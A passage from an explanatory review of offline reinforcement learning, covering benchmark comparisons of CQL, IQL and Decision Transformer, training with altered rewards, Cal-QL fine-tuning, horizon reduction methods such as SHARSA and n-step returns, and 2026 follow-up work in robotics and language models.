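Chen and colleagues reported that Decision Transformer clearly beat CQL on locomotion, averaging 74.7 against 63.9. But they copied CQL's scores from the CQL paper, which used v0, an early release of the datasets. Kostrikov and colleagues objected that Decision Transformer's scores came from a later release, v2, on which methods generally score higher. When both methods use v2 data, CQL averages 77.6, slightly ahead of Decision Transformer. On Hopper's medium-replay data alone, CQL's score rose from 48.6 to 95.

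Weak baselines similarly skewed comparisons in CQL's favour. The CQL paper presented it as the only method to beat cloning on Adroit's human demonstrations. It reported scores of 37.5 for CQL and 34.4 for cloning on the pen task, but the IQL paper reports 63.9 for cloning on the same dataset. In the IQL paper, cloning totals 104.5 over eight Adroit datasets, above CQL's 93.6 and below IQL's 118.1. Most of those points come from the two pen datasets because every method scores close to zero on most of the others, so this ranking depends largely on one task. The CQL paper's comparison also left out BCQ, the earlier method from Montreal, which scored 68.9 on the human pen data in tests by Fu and colleagues.

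FrankaKitchen shows the same reversal. Behavioral cloning's total score rose from 115 in the CQL paper to 154.5 in the IQL paper, which lists CQL at 144.6. Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that most reinforcement learning methods do about as well as imitation in these two domains.

CQL's AntMaze scores vary just as much. The 304 in the table matches the scores in the CQL paper. When Kostrikov and colleagues trained CQL themselves for a different experiment, its total was 152, slightly below TD3+BC's 164. On the two large-maze datasets, CQL scored about 15 each in its own paper and 1 each in that rerun. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues got 34 and 25 on them with another set-up in *Cal-QL* (2023). A lead of a few points on locomotion means very little when runs of one algorithm differ this much. IQL's lead on the larger mazes is harder to attribute to this variation, because even CQL's best score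 on each of the four datasets is below IQL's score in the 2021 comparison.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

A high score doesn't always show that a method has learned from the rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in D4RL's locomotion data with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards, and trained five offline methods on the altered data. On Hopper, a pessimistic method called ATAC often still produced policies much better than cloning or the behaviour policy, and some beat the policies it learned from the true rewards.

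Li and colleagues' explanation combines pessimism with the way episodes in the data end. A Hopper episode stops when the robot falls, so the long episodes are those in which it stayed up, and these also tend to have the highest returns. A pessimistic learner treats anything outside the data as bad, so it prefers actions that keep it within the data for a long time, which on Hopper means staying upright. Cloning lacks this benefit because it copies each action without considering whether the action later leads out of the data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method will do well with a wrong reward if every policy that stays within the data and scores well under that reward is close to optimal.

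The effect weakens where these conditions don't hold. In HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, training with the wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. Medium-replay data comes from many different policies, so a policy can stay within the data and still do well or badly, and the true rewards generally helped. CQL failed with wrong rewards on most of the Walker2d data, while IQL was more robust.

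Li and colleagues recommend training every method on wrong rewards as well as true ones. If a method scores 80 with the true rewards and 75 with all rewards set to zero, the 80 is weak evidence that it can maximise reward. This makes the close locomotion totals even harder to interpret. Even so, researchers kept using D4RL in 2025 and 2026, alongside newer benchmarks such as OGBench, which came from the Berkeley lab.

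### The lab's reply

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, respond to the case for imitation with both theory and experiments. They consider tasks in which the total reward is at most 1, as when a robot either succeeds or fails. They describe the data by a number C\*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and action and how often the data does. C\* is 1 if the best policy produced the data, and larger otherwise. With horizon H, S states and N recorded steps, the expected loss compared with the best policy is at most, leaving out constants and logarithms,

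- (C\* − 1)H/2 + SH/N for cloning
- √(C\*SH/N) + C\*SH/N for a pessimistic method.

When C\* is 1, cloning's bound is SH/N, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can do better in the worst case. With perfect expert data and no further assumptions, then, there is no reason to prefer reinforcement learning. But if C\* is 1.01 and H is 100, cloning's bound contains a loss of 0.5 that no amount of data removes, while the other bound shrinks towards zero. (These are upper limits, so cloning may do better than its bound suggests.)

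Reinforcement learning can also have an advantage on near-expert data if only a few states are critical. For example, a robot can cross an open room in many ways but has to move precisely through the doorway. Reinforcement learning can learn from the rewards that most actions in the open room are good enough, whereas cloning is trained to reproduce the expert's choice everywhere.

Noisy data may help as well. When an expert sometimes makes mistakes and corrects them, the data includes examples of recovery, which a cloned policy otherwise lacks after its first mistake. If such data covers the best policy's path well enough, the pessimistic method's loss can grow with the square root of the horizon, whereas cloning's loss grows linearly even on expert data.

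CQL without special tuning beat cloning on only one of 11 expert datasets. After Kumar and colleagues adjusted its networks based on how the learned Q-values behaved, without running any policies, it beat cloning on eight. Several of those leads are within the noise, and each result averages only three runs. But they also gave cloning an unfair advantage by reporting its best checkpoint from training.

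The results with noisy data are much more striking. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, CQL trained on a noisy expert's data succeeded 86% to 92% of the time, compared with 15% to 33% for cloning trained on an equal amount of clean expert data. This supports deliberately collecting imperfect data for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't help someone who already has a fixed set of clean demonstrations.

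### Fine-tuning with fresh experience

An offline policy can also be fine-tuned online, which means training it further with fresh interaction. Kostrikov and colleagues trained each method for a million more steps. IQL's AntMaze total rose from 370 to 474, and CQL's rose from 152 to 231. CQL's gain came almost entirely from the U-shaped maze, where it reached 99 on both datasets and finished ahead of IQL. It ended at zero on three of the four larger-maze datasets, down from 23 on one of them.

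Nakamoto and colleagues, from Berkeley and Stanford, trace this kind of collapse to values that are too low. Suppose the offline policy's usual action is really worth 8, but CQL values it at 1. During fine-tuning, the robot tries another action and finds it is worth 3. The new action is much worse but looks better, so the policy switches to it. In their experiments, CQL's performance recovered only as its Q-values rose to the right scale, and the robot wasted a lot of experience in the meantime.

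Their method, Cal-QL, sets a floor under the values. CQL's loss pushes down the values of actions the policy would choose. Cal-QL replaces each of those values with

max(Q(s, a), V(s)),

where V(s) is the value of a reference policy, normally the behaviour policy. Once Q falls below V, lowering it further no longer reduces the loss, so the push stops. If the behaviour policy earns 5 in the example, the usual action's value should stay at about 5 or above, and the new action worth 3 no longer looks attractive. The recorded returns provide an estimate of V without any bootstrapping, and the change takes one line of code.

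Over 11 tasks, fine-tuning raised the average score from 44 to 90 with Cal-QL, from 42 to 71 with CQL, and from 50 to 69 with IQL. IQL started highest but improved the least. Dropping pessimism at the start of fine-tuning, by switching from CQL to an ordinary actor-critic method, lowered the score from 42 to 29.

In these tests CQL improved on the mazes, from 62 to 98 on one medium-maze dataset and from 34 to 76 on a large one. It had ended at zero on both in the IQL paper, so those collapses must have been due at least partly to the set-up. But CQL still fell from 55 to 13 on the pen task, where Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. The floor matters most with narrow data like the pen demonstrations. On a varied maze dataset, CQL's values were already on roughly the right scale, and the two methods performed about equally well.

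## The lab's later diagnosis and the use of its methods by others

CQL and IQL both change how values are learned, and for several years so did most new offline methods. In 2024 the Berkeley lab questioned whether value learning was still the main problem. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possible causes of a poor result: the value function may be wrong, the policy may make poor use of a good value function, or the policy may act badly in states it reaches only once it is running.

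### Poor policies from good values

To separate the first two causes, Park and colleagues used methods that learn values without involving a policy, so that several policies could share one value function. They also varied the amount of data for the value function and the policy separately. If the score rises with extra data for the value function but not for the policy, the values are the bottleneck, and the reverse pattern points to the policy. The study took 15,488 training runs across eight environments.

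IQL extracts its policy by weighted cloning, in which better actions count for more. The main alternative was a behaviour-constrained policy gradient, which trains the policy to maximise

Q(s, policy's action) + α × log probability of the recorded action.

The first term moves the policy's action in the direction that raises the Q-value, and the second keeps it near the data. This objective matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings, each a combination of a task and a way of learning values. With IQL's own values, on data that exploring policies had collected for a simulated walker, weighted cloning scored 99 and this objective scored 191. On D4RL's Hopper the two were about equal, at 53 for weighted cloning and 52 for this objective.

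This is partly because weighted cloning can only blend recorded actions. If the robot in the data pushed with forces between 1 and 2, the policy won't push with a force of 3, even when the Q-function assigns higher values to stronger pushes. The weights are also exponential, so an action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², and a few samples can dominate the training. Finally, because every weight is positive, a large network that never sees the same state twice can memorise all the recorded actions, good and bad, which amounts to plain cloning.

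The exception was the large AntMaze, where the choice of value-learning method mattered more. Every extraction method scored 0 with values that only described the behaviour policy, and between 12 and 24 with IQL's values. That maze requires stitching, and tasks that require stitching were also where IQL had most clearly outperformed imitation.

### States that the policy meets only at test time

For the third cause, Park and colleagues trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks and then let it continue with fresh interaction. Along the way they measured how far the policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training states, held-out states from the same dataset, and the states that the policy itself reached. In many of the tasks only the third error fell during the online phase, and it was also the best predictor of performance. The policies had apparently already learned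 about as much as they could about the states in the data. (Distance from one expert's action is a crude measure, since a task may have several good actions.)

Distributional shift can still do harm. BEAR, CQL and IQL deal with unseen actions during training, but the remaining problem here was a shift in states at test time, which the lab's 2020 tutorial had described separately. Pessimism about actions does little to help a policy that is already in an unfamiliar state.

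One remedy is to collect data that covers more states, even if the actions in it are worse. When experts with more noise in their actions supplied the data, IQL generally did better on an ant maze and on the pen task, in line with the lab's earlier results on noisy demonstrations. Another remedy leaves the data alone and corrects each action while the policy is running:

a ← a + β × (gradient of Q with respect to a).

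This nudges the action towards a higher Q-value and takes one line of code. It improved on plain IQL in many of the eight tasks tested. However, it relies on the Q-function being roughly right slightly outside the data, an assumption that conservative methods avoid. Park and colleagues acknowledge the tension, and describe their question of how policies can generalise to new states as diametrically opposed to the field's usual emphasis on pessimism.

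### The curse of horizon

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, then asked whether offline methods can solve hard tasks if they simply get more data. They used OGBench, the lab's newer benchmark, in which a single policy has to reach whatever goal state it is given. Scripts that know nothing of the test goals produce the data by wandering about or moving objects at random. The study used four very long tasks:

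- a robot arm has to rearrange eight cubes
- a robot arm has to solve the puzzle *Lights Out* by pressing buttons, in one version with 20 buttons and in another with 24
- a simulated humanoid has to walk through a giant maze.

The datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion transitions, up to a thousand times the usual size. Park and colleagues removed most of the usual difficulties, including distributional shift. They gave the learner exact positions instead of camera images, dropped test goals that might require generalising beyond the data, and checked that data from the same scripts was good enough for easier versions of the tasks. The study can therefore demonstrate a second obstacle, but it isn't evidence against the first and can't show which matters more on an ordinary dataset.

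None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks. On the 20-button puzzle, IQL succeeded 20% of the time with 10 million transitions and 19% with a billion. In both cases it almost always reached one of the five test goals and never the other four. On the cubes, every standard method scored zero. Park and colleagues enlarged one method's networks to as many as 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. This improved results on some tasks but fully solved none. They tried eight other changes, including transformers, larger batches and longer training, and none helped on every task. With two cubes or 16 buttons, the same methods generally improved with more data.

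The lab's explanation is that bootstrapping error accumulates over the horizon. The BEAR paper had analysed this error, but was concerned with the large errors that unseen actions cause. Small errors can also add up over thousands of steps.

They tested this on a simulated combination lock, a row of states with two possible actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start, so it must choose correctly in every state to reach the goal. The data covered every action in every state equally, which left no unseen actions and no need for conservatism. One learner used ordinary one-step targets. The other used the rewards of 64 recorded steps before relying on its own estimate, which cut the number of backups between the goal and the start by a factor of 64. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's success rate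 fell faster. Both learners fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all.

The 64-step learner uses what is called an n-step return. Its target is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, a′),

where the rewards come from the data and a′ is the learner's own choice after n steps. With n = 50, which Park and colleagues used for the cubes and the maze, a task of 2,000 steps needs 40 backups instead of 2,000.

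The policy has a horizon of its own, because the right first move towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole maze. A hierarchical policy splits this problem in two, with one network choosing a subgoal some 25 or 50 steps ahead and another choosing the actions to get there. Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons:

1. Train one network to imitate which states the data reaches n steps later, and another to imitate the actions that lead there.
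2. Train a Q-function for subgoals with n-step returns. It estimates how well the behaviour policy does, with no maximum over actions.
3. When running, sample 32 subgoals from the first network, pick the one with the highest Q-value, and let the second network act.

The design resembles BCQ, except that the Q-function chooses among subgoals instead of single actions. A variant, double SHARSA, repeats the selection for individual actions. Replacing SHARSA's simple value learning with IQL's did not improve results, so the optimism that had mattered so much on AntMaze was unnecessary here.

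The success rates below are percentages after training on a billion transitions, or 100 million for the maze.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| IQL | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| Contrastive RL | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
| SAC+BC (actor-critic with a cloning term) | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
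| Hierarchical cloning | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| Hierarchical IQL | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

The two versions of SAC+BC give the cleanest comparison because they share the same networks and differ only in the n-step returns. Using n-step returns more than doubled the success rate on three of the tasks but did not help with the cubes. Only hierarchical policies made any progress there, and hierarchical cloning, which learns no values, did best. Contrastive RL, which learns values without bootstrapping, did well in the maze, though its results varied enormously between runs.

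SHARSA is not the best method on every task, and more data sometimes made it worse. On the cubes, its success rate fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion. Almost all of the 21% came from a single goal, which it reached 99% of the time. Park and colleagues say that two levels of hierarchy reduce the accumulation of errors but do not solve it. They also say that SHARSA and n-step returns assume the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches.

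### Replies in 2026

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that shortening the horizon can discard information needed to find the best policy. They construct three small environments in which this happens even with unlimited data. In one, a greedy action earns 1 at every step but triggers a large penalty at the end. If the penalty is 100 and the learner counts only the first 11 rewards, acting greedily appears to earn 11 but actually earns −89, so it looks better than the patient alternative, which earns 0.

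That example assumes that the learner ignores everything after the segment. N-step returns and SHARSA add an estimated value for the state at the end of the segment, so the penalty can still affect the estimated values of earlier actions. The other two examples assume that the learner only sees segments starting after the decisive action, which is a problem with how one divides the data. The proofs are a fair warning about training on short windows, but they don't show that Park and colleagues' methods lose this information. Nidadala and Guthi propose, as a condition for safety, that no two policies with different total returns may look identical in every segment the learner can use. Checking this in practice would require knowing a lot about the returns of policies nobody has run.

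The more practical drawback of n-step returns is that they undervalue a good action when bad ones happened to follow it in the data. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, avoid this by using recorded segments as bounds instead of targets. Suppose that after some action the next eight recorded steps earned 5 in total and led to a state worth 20. Without discounting or randomness, the action must be worth at least 25, since one could always repeat those steps. If the network's estimate is 18, their method pushes it up. If the estimate is 30, this bound does not change it, whereas an n-step target would pull it down to 25. A second penalty pushes down later values that would imply a higher return from an earlier state than the best possible play could earn.

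On OGBench's giant humanoid maze, this method succeeded 75.7% of the time using segments of 64 steps. One-step learning never succeeded, and n-step learning peaked at 38.4% with n = 4 and fell to 6.1% with n = 64. The 6.1% is hard to reconcile with the 91% in the table above, where n was 50. The amount of data may partly explain the difference, because Park and colleagues' n-step method succeeded only 1% of the time in the maze with a million transitions. Unlike Park and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues follow offline training with live interaction, so their 75.7% is not a purely offline result.

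Abraham and colleagues found that the average Q-value rose above zero in 14 of 15 one-step runs in this maze, although every reward was 0 or −1 and no true value could be positive. The new method kept its values in the possible range. Its weakness is that one lucky recording in a random environment can set a bound that is too high. But when the researchers added noise to the actions, the method still did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level.

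Another approach is to divide and conquer. If reaching a goal takes 1,000 steps, a learner can combine estimates for the first and last 500, build each of those from two shorter estimates, and so on. In the best case, this takes about 10 rounds of combining instead of 1,000 backups. Transitive RL, a 2026 method, does this with subgoals from the same recorded trajectory and uses IQL's expectile loss to favour the better subgoals.

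*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in Transitive RL. First, Transitive RL treats lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them. In the paper's example, an action leads with equal chance to a state one step from the goal or to one ten steps away, and Transitive RL estimates the total distance as 2 steps when it should be about 6.4. Second, it never trains on a start and a goal from different trajectories, so it struggles with stitching. *GTRL* adds back the one-step Bellman target that divide and conquer was meant to replace. This target averages over chance outcomes and needs no subgoal.

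Chowdhury and colleagues make only offline comparisons. On five OGBench tasks that require stitching, they report average success rates of 35.2% for their method, 21.3% for IQL and 9.8% for Transitive RL, below the 13.8% for plain cloning. On ten standard tasks without randomness, the averages were 72.7% for their method, 55.2% for Transitive RL and 53.5% for IQL. Their method still relies on one-step backups for pairs of separated points, so the horizon problem remains for the pairs where stitching matters most.

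### Use in robots, language models and teaching

In robotics, the ideas now mostly serve as a starting point for further learning. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) improved a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They first trained it offline on demonstrations, earlier robots' successes and failures, and exploratory data. Then 16 two-armed robots practised for four hours on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. People stepped in when necessary, and the system kept updating the robots' shared policy as they practised.

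The system keeps IQL's idea of valuing a state by its better recorded actions, but it learns the whole distribution of the recorded actions' Q-values and takes a quantile instead of an expectile. If half the actions have a Q-value of 0 and half have 10, IQL's expectile at τ = 0.7 is 7, while the 0.7 quantile is 10, a value that some recorded actions have. The quantile can also miss rare successes. If only a tenth of the actions have a Q-value of 10, it drops to 0. Where the distribution is spread out, the system lowers τ, which is a mild form of conservatism. It replaces IQL's weighted cloning with an extraction method that follows the gradient of the Q-function, as Park and colleagues had recommended in 2024. For long tasks, it uses n-step returns in the offline phase.

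On the four long tasks, human evaluators scored each step. The average scores were 0.68 for supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, 0.73 for an imitation method that learns from successful live attempts, 0.79 for the new system after its offline phase, and 0.91 after its live phase. The live phase contributed about half of the new system's improvement over fine-tuning. The offline gain is hard to credit to the algorithm alone, because the offline phase used more data than fine-tuning, which used only the demonstrations.

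Wang and colleagues also compared their system with the training recipe of π\*0.6, a 2025 robot model from Physical Intelligence co-authored by Levine. This recipe alternates between collecting attempts on the robot and training offline on the results, so it is not purely offline either. It uses values to estimate how much better than expected each action was, and conditions the policy on that estimate. Wang and colleagues tested their own multi-task version of the recipe, which scored 0.77 on the long tasks, so the score is weak evidence of how well π\*0.6 itself performs.

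In 2022, *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, by Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, presented a purely offline version of IQL for language models. The method treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as an action. It learns values from recorded text and uses them to shift a language model's probabilities towards tokens with a higher advantage.

IQL has lasted better than CQL as a research baseline. Both studies led by Park include IQL in their experiments, as do Abraham and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues, but none of the four lists CQL among the methods it trains. CQL now serves more as an illustration, as when Chowdhury and colleagues cite it as the standard example of a conservative value function. IQL also appears in teaching material outside robotics, including the 2026 survey of reinforcement learning for economists.
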